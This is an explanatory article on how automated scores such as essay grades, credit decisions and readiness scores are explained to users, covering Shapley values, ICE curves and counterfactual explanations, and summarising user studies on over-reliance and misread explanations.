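# Explaining Automated Scores to Users: Spotting Faults, Learning from Outputs and Keeping Trust

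## What people need to know about an automated score

An automated score is a number on a scale that a computer system gives to a person, a piece of work or an item. Lenders use credit scores, property websites publish price estimates, schools grade essays with software, and developers have language models rate the answers of other language models. The person who receives the score often sees only the number. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies how to make such systems understandable, have built many methods for showing where an output came from. Only studies of users can show whether those methods help the people who use the output.

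A student submits an essay to a grading tool and gets 62 out of 100 when she expected about 75. She may wonder whether the score is wrong, what it could teach her about writing, and whether she should keep using the tool. Each question calls for different information. If the software lost a page of her essay, for example, learning that would answer the first question but teach her nothing about writing.

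A local explanation is an account of why one case got its score, such as why an essay got 62, rather than how the grader works in general. A faulty score is wrong for the case at hand, and even a tool that is very accurate on average produces some. A student's mental model is her idea of how the tool scores essays, perhaps that it counts grammar mistakes and rewards long words. She will form one even if nobody explains the tool to her. Task learning is a lasting gain in her own skill, which researchers measure after taking the tool away.

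Trust in a tool is easy to confuse with reliance on it, which means following its advice. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, trace most definitions of trust in AI to two older papers, one on organisations and one on automation. Both treat trust as an attitude in which the trusting party expects things to go well and accepts the risk that they will not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly distinguishes a general impression of a system from the case-by-case acceptance or rejection of what it offers. Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people typically do this unintentionally. Kim and colleagues point out that, strictly, a rating given in a laboratory with nothing at stake measures confidence and not trust. Much of the experimental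 work relies on such ratings, so in everyday research usage trust means the user's stated confidence in the tool. This confidence can differ from reliance. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), for example, trusted AI little but relied on it heavily.

### Where a score can go wrong

Scores fail in several places, and what would expose the failure differs from one place to the next.

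| Where the fault arises | In the essay grader | What the student would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The upload dropped the last page, so the grader scored an essay without a conclusion | The text as the grader received it |
| A wrong weight | Length counts for more than any teacher would allow | How many points length added or took away |
| An ignored combination of inputs | Rare words earn points even where the writer misuses them | How the grader treats the two features together |
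| An unusual case | The essay is a dialogue, and the grader learned from ordinary essays | How closely the essay resembles those the grader learned from |
| Chance variation | The same essay gets 62 on one run and 69 on the next | Scores from several runs, or a range |
| An unfaithful explanation | The stated reason is weak evidence, the real one is length | Whether the score moves when she changes the evidence alone |

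Wrong input data is the easiest of these faults to catch. The student knows that her essay has a conclusion, so she can object that the tool missed it without knowing how grading software works. A wrong weight is harder to catch, because she must have her own view of how much length should count, and beginners often have none. She also needs to know how much it did count, because nobody can tell from a ranking of factors alone that a weight is excessive. In Sunny (2025), *Trust in Transparency*, a participant trying out a loan decision system gathered that income counted for more than sex but could not tell how much more. Sunny interviewed only seven people, all from his neighbourhood and wider circle of friends, so this is an anecdote, but it illustrates the problem well.

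Faults are even harder to spot when the grader doesn't account for how features combine. Suppose it adds 5 points for rare vocabulary and subtracts 2 for misused words, whatever the essay. A writer who misuses every rare word still gains 3 points. Each entry looks sensible on its own. The grader lacks a rule that misused words earn nothing, but a list of separate contributions doesn't show a missing rule, so the student would have to think of it herself.

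Breaking a score of 62 into parts may not help at all if the essay is unusual or the grader varies from run to run, because the parts can add up perfectly even when the score is unreliable. For example, a grader that was not trained on essays written as dialogue still returns a number that looks as precise as any other.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the score. An unfaithful explanation gives the wrong reasons, though the score itself may be fine. Close reading won't reveal the error, because a plausible false reason reads just like a true one. If a student is told that weak evidence lowered her grade, she can strengthen the evidence and resubmit, but better evidence usually makes an essay longer too, so she can't tell which change affected the grade.

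All of this assumes that she checks the score, which she had reason to do because the 62 surprised her. If one of these faults had produced the 75 she expected, she might well have closed the window without checking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

### What users of a bird identification app asked for

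The most detailed account of what users want is *Help Me Help the AI*, a study of Merlin, a free phone app with over a million downloads. Merlin identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, so it returns names instead of numbers. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 of its active users for about an hour each in the summer of 2022. They chose people who ranged from beginners to experts in birding, and from users who did not know that Merlin contained AI to people who build AI systems for a living.

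In a survey, the participants wanted answers to practically all of ten kinds of question about the app, such as what data it had learned from, how well it performs, and why it gave one answer and not another. When interviewers then asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten of the 20 said they would not go far out of their way, and one preferred to leave the app's inner workings a mystery. Those willing to make an effort had either a strong background in AI or an exceptional interest in birds. Users who tick a box in a survey to say they would like an explanation may therefore not be willing to do much to get one.

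Participants became interested again when the conversation turned from the system to its use. All 20 wanted information that would help them get better results. Eight asked the app to show its confidence, and one of them explained that without a percentage there was no way to gauge how correct an answer was. Six wanted to understand what the app could and could not do. Some had already tested it themselves by playing it bird impersonations and other animals' sounds, or by clipping a recording and removing the location to see what changed. Others wanted more detailed output, such as the moment in a recording when the app detected a given species, so that they could check by ear. Participants made these requests before the researchers showed them any explanations, so it is less likely that the study gave them the ideas.

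The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they drew mock-up explanations for three real identifications. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder could make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. Looking at these, participants named four uses for an explanation:

- Fourteen wanted to become better at identifying birds on their own.
- Seven wanted to decide when to believe the app.
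- Four wanted to supply it with better photos and recordings.
- Three, all with a strong AI background, wanted to give the developers more useful feedback.

The counts show how many people brought up each use in open conversation, so a low number does not mean that the others rejected it. Still, twice as many people mentioned learning as mentioned trust, although researchers usually argue for explanations on the grounds of trust. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because Merlin has expertise that most of its users lack and want. If so, the student who scored 62 resembles a Merlin user, while a loan applicant, who has no interest in learning credit analysis, does not.

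When participants wanted to know when to believe the app, they were also thinking more about single answers than about the app as a whole. They described Merlin as trustworthy, but Kim and colleagues, who analysed the same interviews, found that they still checked its identifications before accepting them. One participant was already trying to give the app better inputs by choosing side-profile photos and adjusting their contrast before uploading them. Such users wanted an explanation to hint at which change would work.

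The mock-ups took four forms. Heatmaps coloured the regions of the photo that mattered to the result, and examples showed similar photos from the system's training data. Concept explanations listed named features such as "long beak", each with a number for or against the species. Prototype explanations drew boxes on the user's photo and matched each box to the same part of a known bird. Fourteen participants preferred prototypes, many of them because birders reason and teach part by part. Ten found the heatmaps too coarse, and a common complaint was that they merely highlighted the bird. The examples were easy to understand, but many participants thought they added little.

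The concept list is the closest to an explanation of a score, because it consists of contributions that add up to a total. Participants liked being able to check it item by item. One said they would not believe the identification if the list included red feathers and the bird had none. But seven participants wanted the numbers to be easier to understand, and one asked whether 1.7 was good.

### What users make of a bare number

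Merlin gave its users an answer without a number, and they wanted a number too. When a tool does show a number, people want to know what it means.

Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, studied AI estimates of how many people an anonymous Reddit post could describe. A post that reveals only that its writer is a woman in the United States could describe about 170 million people. If she mentions that she plays tennis, the estimate drops to around 11 million, and each further detail lowers it again. The researchers drew comics in which a character uses a tool to get this estimate for a draft post. Each of 44 Reddit users read three comics and wrote about how the character understood the result, what obstacles came up and what happened next, giving 132 responses in total. The comics showed the estimate in five designs: a raw number, a meter, a label of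 low, moderate or high risk, a breakdown by who might be looking, and a breakdown by how much each disclosed detail added.

In 98 of the 132 reactions, the character became more aware of the risk. In 83, the character also lacked an explanation of why a detail was dangerous or what the result meant. One participant described a character who could not work out how the tool calculated its percentage or which combinations of details were most dangerous. Seventeen reactions included a question about how the tool reached its estimate, and 16 included one about what it had overlooked, such as a username or older posts.

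Participants filled the gap with their own theories. One, trying to understand the risk that a location added, asked what the odds had been without it. Raising the odds by a third could take them from 3% to 4%, which hardly matters, or from 60% to 80%, which could decide whether the user posts. The display left out the baseline value, the reference score from which contributions are counted, and a contribution means little to a user who doesn't know it.

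People can struggle to interpret a score even when no AI is involved. In *PrivacyAkinator* (2026), participants calculated privacy risk scores by hand, using a standard set of worksheets, and got results between 152 and 739. Several could not tell which scores called for action, and one complained that the numbers meant little "without some kind of baseline".

The Reddit study is weakened by its method, because participants wrote about fictional characters and the survey prompted them to supply obstacles by asking outright what the character encountered. Firmer evidence comes from the seven participants who misread the risk themselves, all in designs that showed numbers. A result of 20 meant that only 20 people fitted the description, but some took it for a 1 in 20 chance of identification, and one wrote that the character would feel relieved. Another participant took a result of 100 people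 to mean 100% certainty.

The differences in how people ranked the designs were not statistically significant, though the breakdown by disclosed detail did best, with 46% of those who saw it ranking it first. It also drew slightly more questions than the others about how the tool made its calculations.

Similar complaints came from people who had a writing tool in front of them. In *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) had 22 Korean university students write an email in English with a tool that offered four rewordings of any passage they selected. To choose among them, the students could open five aids: an "AI Score" shown as a percentage, a translation back into Korean, a written explanation of tone, example sentences from published texts, and figures on how common an expression is.

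Students trusted the AI Score least of the five and the example sentences most. Ten students were troubled that they could not see how the tool arrived at the score. One lost faith in it at first use, when it gave a low score to a rewording that seemed good and a high score to a bad one. Students still opened the AI Score in 46% of their rewordings on average, compared with 8% for the example sentences, because reading examples in a foreign language takes more effort than glancing at a percentage. Twelve students liked the score as a quick way to sort the suggestions, and six used it to break ties.

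At least one student misunderstood the score, taking it for a sign of correctness. The metric behind it favours rewordings that keep the meaning of a passage while changing its words and structure, so a correct sentence that stays close to the original can score lower than one that changes more. The same student noticed that accepting a suggestion and rewording it again raised the score from 78 to 90, and kept doing this in the belief that the English was improving. A short note explaining what the score measured might have saved the student this effort.

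Some students also wanted a score for their own original sentence, to compare with the score for the rewording. The metric could not provide one, because it only measures a rewording against its original.

### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from one

Interviews and surveys are good ways to find out which questions people have and where a display confuses them. Designers would struggle to guess much of this. For example, birders had to point out that the Merlin mock-ups used "white body" where they would say "wingbars". What people say they want is weaker evidence of what would help them, because a user can ask for an explanation, like it and still accept wrong answers.

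Two of the Merlin participants anticipated this problem. One feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would lead learners to accumulate false knowledge. Another feared that it would encourage people to "double down" on the mistake.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that they had a point. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 50 people online for each test, showed them a computer's bird identifications with explanations but no species names, and asked whether each identification was right. With one kind of prototype explanation, the form that Merlin's users would later prefer, participants believed 73% of the correct identifications and 54% of the wrong ones. Participants across the experiments still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy was 6.2% higher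 for low-risk uses and 10.9% higher for high-risk ones.

The test was not entirely fair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the values such a model uses to weigh its matches, and that it asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities that people judge very differently. The participants were also not Merlin's birders, who might have spotted a bad match. HIVE compared their answers with chance, not with the answers of a group that saw no explanations, so the 54% cannot show that the explanations made anyone more gullible. It does show that people given the kind of explanation users ask for can still accept more than half of the mistakes they are shown.

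## How a score is explained, and what each kind of explanation leaves out

A student who scores 62 on an essay may ask how many points she lost because of its length, which sentences lowered her score, what a longer essay would have scored, or what it would take to reach 70. Researchers have developed different kinds of explanation for these questions, and she often can't reliably infer the answer to one from the answer to another.

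### Contributions in a linear grader

A linear grader multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose one starts every essay at 57 points, adds 0.05 for each word and takes off 2 for each grammar mistake. An essay of 300 words with 5 mistakes gets 57 + 15 − 10 = 62.

A feature attribution divides such a score among the inputs. The obvious way is to credit length with 15 points, but this compares the essay with a blank page, which hardly anyone hands in. A comparison with the average essay is usually more helpful. If the average essay has 400 words and 3 mistakes, it scores 71, and the contribution of input i to the student's score is

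b_i(x_i − mean_i)

where b_i is the weight of the input, x_i is its value in her essay and mean_i is its average value. Length contributes 0.05 × (300 − 400) = −5 points and mistakes contribute −2 × (5 − 3) = −4. Together they account for the drop from the baseline value of 71 to her 62.

So the same 300 words are worth +15 points against a blank page and −5 against the average essay, and both figures are correct.

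With a yes-or-no label, the comparison is usually obvious. When a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why it was not approved. A score of 62 has no single alternative. The student might ask why she did not get the average of 71, the 75 she expected or a perfect 100, and the reasons could differ.

"Length lowered your score" is true whether the loss was half a point or 20 points. A user can judge how much length mattered only if the explanation also gives the loss in points and she knows the scale. Five points out of 100 may be trivial, unless the pass mark is 65 and she scored just below it.

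### Shapley values, and why a contribution is not a promise

In the linear grader, a word is worth 0.05 points whatever else the essay contains. In most modern systems, the effect of one input depends on the others, so it is less obvious how to divide the score among the inputs.

In this invented example, an athlete gets a readiness score each morning that measures how fit she is to train. The baseline is 70. Poor sleep alone takes off 10 points and a raised heart rate alone takes off 6, but both together take off 24. This morning she has both, so her score is 46. How many of the 24 points are due to sleep?

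One could start from the baseline, introduce the poor sleep and then the raised heart rate, and note how far the score falls at each step. But the answer depends on the order:

| Order | Change due to sleep | Change due to heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep first | 70 to 60, or −10 | 60 to 46, or −14 |
| Heart rate first | 64 to 46, or −18 | 70 to 64, or −6 |
| Average | −14 | −10 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of a team whose members are worth more together than apart. For a score with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

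φ_i = Σ s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × (v(S and i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and s is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs it is always one half, so the table uses a plain average.

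Shapley values always add up to the score minus the baseline. In any one order, the steps lead from the baseline to the score, so they add up to that difference. Averaging each feature's step over all orders keeps the total the same. Here, −14 and −10 add up to −24. In a linear grader, the order makes no difference, and the Shapley value is b_i(x_i − mean_i).

The athlete would be wrong to conclude from sleep's contribution of −14 that a good night would have given her 14 more points. With normal sleep and a raised heart rate, she would have scored 64, which is 18 more than she got. Lowering only her heart rate would have brought her score to 60, a gain of 14, although heart rate's contribution was only −10. She also can't add the two gains together, because they total 32, while fixing both problems would add only 24 points.

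The discrepancy comes from the 8 points that are lost only when both problems occur together. Shapley's method splits them equally, 4 to each input, but the athlete regains all 8 by fixing either one. A contribution can also overstate the gain from fixing an input. If the two problems together took off only 12 points, sleep would have a Shapley value of −8, but fixing it alone would gain only 6.

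She could not work this out from the explanation. A different tool that always took off 14 for poor sleep and 10 for a raised heart rate would give her the same score with the same contributions, but with that tool a good night's sleep would raise her score by 14. Some methods list the effect of each pair of inputs separately, which would distinguish the two tools. The calculation still assumes that sleep can change while heart rate stays the same. If sleeping better also brought her heart rate down to normal, her score would rise by 24.

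### Shapley values for essay scores

Developers often explain real models with SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to calculate or estimate Shapley values. In *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, Kumar and Boulanger (2020) applied SHAP to a neural network that grades the style of stories by American seventh-graders on a scale from 0 to 6. The network's inputs were 282 measurements of the text, such as its word count, variety of vocabulary and number of sentence fragments.

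They illustrate the arithmetic with a case that has five inputs. It starts from a baseline of 3.76, the average of all predicted scores, and ends at a score of 2.46:

3.76 − 0.46 + 0.10 − 0.63 − 0.54 + 0.23 = 2.46

The researchers estimated the values because 282 inputs can be ordered in too many ways to try them all. The slowest version of SHAP took about 8 hours to explain 314 essays for their smallest network and 16 hours for their largest. Faster versions took a few seconds and did no worse in their tests, so it is practical to explain an essay while the student is still revising it.

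An explanation can correctly describe how a grader scores essays even when its scoring is flawed. The contributions showed that the network gave essays credit for containing many sentence fragments and marked them down for having none. It also rewarded a low number of direct objects per clause, although the marking criteria asked for varied sentences. One very short essay got a 3 from the network and a 1 from the human raters. Its spelling and grammar were so poor that the software missed the direct object in "broke my finger", and the essay gained credit for appearing to lack one.

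An expert could spot these oddities, but a seventh-grader would probably not know what to do with "adjacent_overlap_verb_sent", the network's label for verbs that recur from one sentence to the next. Kumar and Boulanger left translating such labels into classroom language for later work. They also point out that these measurements don't show the student where in the essay the problem is.

### Checking whether contributions are faithful

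Contributions are calculated to add up to the score, so their sum is not evidence that they are faithful to the model. Kumar and Boulanger tested faithfulness by switching off a random quarter of the inputs, 500 times for each essay, and comparing the network's new score with the score implied by the remaining contributions. When the score moved by more than 0.1 points, the explanations detected the change in only about 42% of cases for the smallest network and about 52% for the largest. With a threshold of 0.25 points, the figures rose to 62% for the smallest network and 75% for the largest.

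Estimation errors probably explain some of the misses, but even exact Shapley values can fail such a test. In the readiness example, the predicted score after cancelling the −14 for sleep is 60, but the tool would give 64.

Many newer graders read the text directly, so they have no list of measurements among which to divide the score. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) studied six graders of this kind. They give separate scores for expression and for conventions such as grammar on three writing tasks for students in sixth and eighth grade, with about 12,700 responses per task. To use SHAP, the researchers described each response by 61 measurements of their own and trained a second model to predict the grader's score from these. The contributions they calculated therefore belong to the second model, not to the grader.

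The contributions therefore explain the grader's scores only as far as the stand-in matches the grader. Hemenway and Wolfe measured the match by R², the share of the variation in the grader's scores that the stand-in reproduces. Three simple stand-ins, which first condensed the measurements into a few broad groups or factors, had R² values between 0.26 and 0.86. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent interactions, reached 0.81 to 0.95. The comparison if anything favors the simple models, because the researchers tested them on the same responses used to fit them, but tested the random forest on responses left out of its training.

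An R² of 0.81 still allows substantial errors on single essays. If the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a stand-in with an R² of 0.81 typically misses by about 4 points, and one with an R² of 0.95 by about 2. When each contribution in a student's explanation is only 2 or 3 points, errors of this size may mean that it explains a score she did not get. The stand-in can also match the scores for the wrong reasons. Essays with more evidence tend to be longer, so the stand-in can predict the score from length even when the grader bases it on evidence.

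The names of the measurements can also mislead. "Evidence strength" in this study combines the frequency of certain marker phrases with a completeness measure that rises until the response has five sentences. A student who saw "evidence strength" in her explanation might look for better evidence, when adding a few marker phrases would have changed the measurement.

Such details are especially important because people may trust a score more when they hear how its explanation works. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) found that disclosing the SHAP mechanism raised stated trust.

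### Highlighted sentences and scores for parts of the writing

Highlighting explains a text's score more directly. A simple method deletes one sentence at a time, has the grader score the rest, and colours each sentence by how much the score changed. Unlike a list of measurements, the colours show the student where to look, but they don't show her what is wrong there or how many points the score changed.

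Deletion also works poorly when sentences depend on each other. If an essay states its main claim twice, removing either statement may leave the score unchanged, so each looks unimportant, even though removing both could ruin the essay.

Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach (2026), in *Through the Sentence Lens*, argue that existing attribution methods are either counterintuitive or too complex for the classroom, and trained models that score each sentence instead. Human raters had scored only whole essays, so the researchers derived approximate sentence scores by removing parts of the text. Scoring by sentence reduced accuracy somewhat. For language quality, most of the sentence-level models scored whole essays about as well as an ordinary grader. For content, the models worked better on tasks with shorter texts. This is plausible because an argument can run through a whole page, whereas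 a spelling mistake sits in one sentence.

*Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, 2025) splits the grade by skill instead of by location. It uses language models to score subtraits, the narrower skills that make up a trait such as organisation. Teachers and students can discuss these scores, but each one can also be wrong, and they correlated only modestly with human subtrait scores. Human subtrait scores also correlated only modestly with human scores for the whole trait, so a low subtrait score may have had little to do with a low grade.

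Some recent graders use a language model to turn the marking criteria into specific features and assess the essay on each. A conventional model then combines these assessments with general measurements of the text into a score. The contributions to the score then come from qualities that a student would recognise, but she still can't see why the language model gave her essay a low value on one of them.

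### Changing one input at a time

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows what score one case would get if a single input took other values. To draw it, the software changes that input step by step, holds the others fixed and records the score each time. For this morning's readiness score, the curve for sleep runs from 46 with poor sleep to 64 with normal sleep. The athlete can therefore see the 18-point gain, which the Shapley value did not show. On a morning when her heart rate was normal, the curve would run from 60 to 70.

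An input can have a steep curve even when it has little effect on the present score. In the linear grader, length contributes 0 points to the score of a 400-word essay, because that length is average. But the essay's curve for length is as steep as any other essay's, since each additional word still adds 0.05 points.

Holding the other inputs fixed can also make a forecast unrealistic. Kumar and Boulanger took a short essay that scored 3.47 after a first revision and forecast its score at eight levels of verb repetition. The highest forecast was 3.65. When they rewrote the essay to remove the repeated verbs, it scored 3.98, a gain almost three times the forecast. The new wording had also changed other measurements. This was a single essay, and the researchers made the revisions themselves, but any student would face the same difficulty, because replacing a verb changes other things about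 the sentence too.

### The smallest change that reaches a target

A counterfactual explanation starts from the score that the user wants and works back to the inputs. The software searches for a changed case x′ that lies as close as possible to the actual case x and still reaches the target:

minimise distance(x, x′) such that score(x′) ≥ target

The target for a rejected loan application is approval, but for a numerical score the user or the designer has to choose a target, and the advice may depend on that choice. If the athlete aims for a readiness of 60, either a normal heart rate or normal sleep would be enough. If she aims for 65, she needs both.

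To choose between two changes that both reach 60, the software needs a measure of distance that sets how many heartbeats per minute count as much as an hour of sleep. If the heart rate change counts as smaller, the software tells the athlete that she could have reached 60 by lowering her heart rate. She may then conclude that heart rate was her main problem, although sleep has the larger Shapley value.

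The smallest change that raises a score may not improve the writing. With the linear grader, adding 60 words of padding would raise the student's score from 62 to 65. An explanation that reports this describes the grader accurately but gives bad writing advice. Designers can exclude such changes, but then the explanation no longer shows how easy the grader is to fool.

### Reasons in ordinary sentences

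A rationale justifies a score in words, and a person or a language model can write it. The writer typically starts from the essay, the marking criteria and the score, and produces a comment such as "the argument is clear but the evidence is thin". Students can understand this without training, and the writer can mention faults that no list of measurements covers.

Unlike Shapley values, a rationale does not have to account for the score numerically. It usually gives no baseline or points, and a language model given a faulty score can write a fluent justification for it. Developers can limit this risk by using other software for the calculation and the language model only for the wording. For example, Hemenway and Wolfe calculated their figures first, then had a language model summarise how the results compared with the marking criteria.

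### What people make up when an explanation is silent

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) found that users often do not notice when their question goes beyond what a partial explanation covers. If they did notice, a partial explanation would do little harm.

The researchers trained a neural network to score applications for a higher credit card limit from 0 to 100, with approval at 50. The network used six facts about the applicant, such as the percentage of payments made on time and the share of available credit already in use. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. Each studied an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31, and saw three explanations of this score one at a time: SHAP contributions, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves.

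For each explanation, participants had to say which three factors affected the score most, whether a given factor had raised or lowered it, what would happen if that factor increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation contained all four answers. Participants read correctly what an explanation did show, but they rarely concluded that it left a question open. They usually worked out an answer from their own assumptions:

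| Explanation | What participants inferred | How many of the nine | Why it does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP contributions | The size and sign of a contribution show what changing the factor would do | 4 | If heavy use of credit lowered the score, using even more would hardly raise it |
| Counterfactual | The factors in the smallest change mattered most | 7 | The smallest change can leave out the factor with the largest contribution |
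| ICE curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how much the factor mattered to this score | 9 | A factor at its average value can have a steep curve and no contribution |
| ICE curves | Alex's curves also hold for other applicants | 9 | The curves depend on Alex's other inputs |

Xuan and colleagues call these leaky explanations. They borrow the term from programming, where a "leaky abstraction" is a simplification that works until someone needs one of the details it hides. For example, readers have to know how the software drew a curve to know that it can't be used to rank the factors, and the chart doesn't show how it was drawn.

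All nine participants assumed that they could add up the effects of several ICE curves to plan a change for Alex. The researchers counted this question as one that the curves could answer, which may have been generous. In the readiness example, adding up the effects shown by the two curves gives 32 points, but only 24 are available.

The researchers then showed participants all three explanations side by side to see whether they would correct themselves once they had the missing information. Together, the explanations contained the answers to all four questions, but participants tended to pick the one they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the factors by their ICE curves, saw that the contributions roughly agreed, and took this as proof that the curves were the right explanation to use. Another did not understand the contributions and relied on the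 curves alone.

A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. One participant looked at the factor contributions for Alex, then received a ranking of the factors for all applicants and was confused that the two rankings differed. Another read about contributions and still believed that the factors in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had given them correct information but had not told them that their earlier reasoning was wrong, so they had no reason to give it up. This is consistent with research on misconceptions, in which people revise a false belief more readily when a text names it, explains why it is false and offers an alternative.

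### A guide to the limits of an explanation

Xuan and colleagues built this principle into a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It works out what the user is asking and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If not, the chatbot says why and shows an explanation that can. For example, if a user looking at an ICE curve asks which factor mattered most, the chatbot explains that the curve varies one factor at a time and so cannot compare them, then shows the contributions. A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, while ordinary software calculates every chart.

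The researchers tested the guide online with 316 people. Each saw either SHAP contributions or ICE curves for two sample applicants. One group had only the chart and a short note on what it showed. A second could also question a chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits but offered no other explanation, and a third used the full guide. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without any help. Four could be answered from the chart, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

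| Correct answers | Chart and note | Chatbot that states the limits | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Contributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People with only a chart of curves recognised about one unanswerable question in six. The full guide raised this to three in five, and it clearly beat the chatbot that only stated the limits. Its users also did better on the answerable questions, by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of chart, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often.

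Part of the gain over the chart alone may come from how the researchers prepared people. They told both chatbot groups that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and could not reveal, and showed them sample questions similar to those in the test. Both groups also had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant, and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since both groups had the same instructions and spent about the same time.

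None of the groups tested used the earlier chatbot, which only supplied further explanations, so the evidence that it fails comes only from the nine interviews. Everyone also took the test right after seeing the sample applicants, so it is unclear whether they would still recognise the limits of a chart weeks later, when looking at their own credit score.

People also seemed to dislike hearing only about limits. Among those who saw contributions, people who used the chatbot that stated the limits rated the contributions as less detailed than people who had the same chart alone. The rating recovered with the full guide. Most users evidently wanted more than their chart could offer. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions people asked the two chatbots, and estimated that 77.5% went beyond the explanation on the screen.

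## Noticing that a single score is wrong

A teacher reviews an automated grader's score of 78 for an essay that repeats itself for two pages. The explanation attributes 15 points to length. To correct the score, she has to read the explanation, notice that 15 points for length is odd for a padded essay, judge how many of those points the essay did not deserve, and choose a lower grade, perhaps 68. If she finds the 15 points suspicious but leaves the 78 unchanged, she has detected the fault without correcting it.

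Most experiments measure only the end of this process. Researchers choose a case that the tool gets wrong, or plant an error, as some have done with the ratings of language models, and record how far each participant's final judgement is from the faulty score. If participants stay close to that score, the researchers can't easily tell whether the participants skipped the explanation, missed the odd entry, or saw it and misjudged its effect. The researchers also need a comparison group that sees the score without an explanation, because people can often tell from the case alone that something is wrong, as the teacher can when she sees that the essay is repetitive.

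### The apartment price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They asked people recruited online to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model used two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

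The other version kept these three numbers and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices, and their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were identical for all but one of the apartments in the study.

Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its prediction. Each group was split between a two-input and an eight-input version of the model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, so only the presentation of the model differed. The visible coefficients also serve as a local explanation here, as they would for the linear essay grader. In the first two experiments, another group made estimates without a model.

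In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments whose real prices they then learned. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The last two apartments were traps. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, although the two-input model put it at $1,190,000. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at

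$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would have priced the same apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay another $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, but the value the model added for each bathroom did not depend on the number of bedrooms.

People who saw the two-input formula best predicted the model's output, so they had understood how it worked. This did not help them correct for the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment. Participants who saw coefficients stayed closer to that price than those who saw only the prediction.

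For the real two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, but those who saw coefficients were further from the actual sale price. People who had no model came closer to the sale price than those who had one, so the prediction itself had pulled estimates upwards.

On ordinary apartments, people who had the model made better estimates than people who did not, and they would have done better still by copying its predictions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a more recent house price study with counterfactual explanations, also found that participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. Routinely doubting the model would therefore have made most estimates worse. Users instead needed to recognise the exceptions, and seeing the model's formula did not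 help them do so.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of visible coefficients on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Basic design | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, to match typical US homes | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | First estimates before people heard of the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | A warning about unusual apartments for half the participants | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

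The second experiment rules out the possibility that New York's high prices had simply confused people from elsewhere.

### First estimates and warnings

In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew a model existed. They then went through them again with the model's prediction and a reminder of their own first estimate. This time, people who saw coefficients corrected the model's mistakes about as well as everyone else.

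First estimates also let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, a measure of how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $700,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and ends at $1,100,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight they gave it is 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-input formula and people who had the eight-input model without its coefficients. It also did not matter whether the researchers attributed the predictions to a model or to a human expert.

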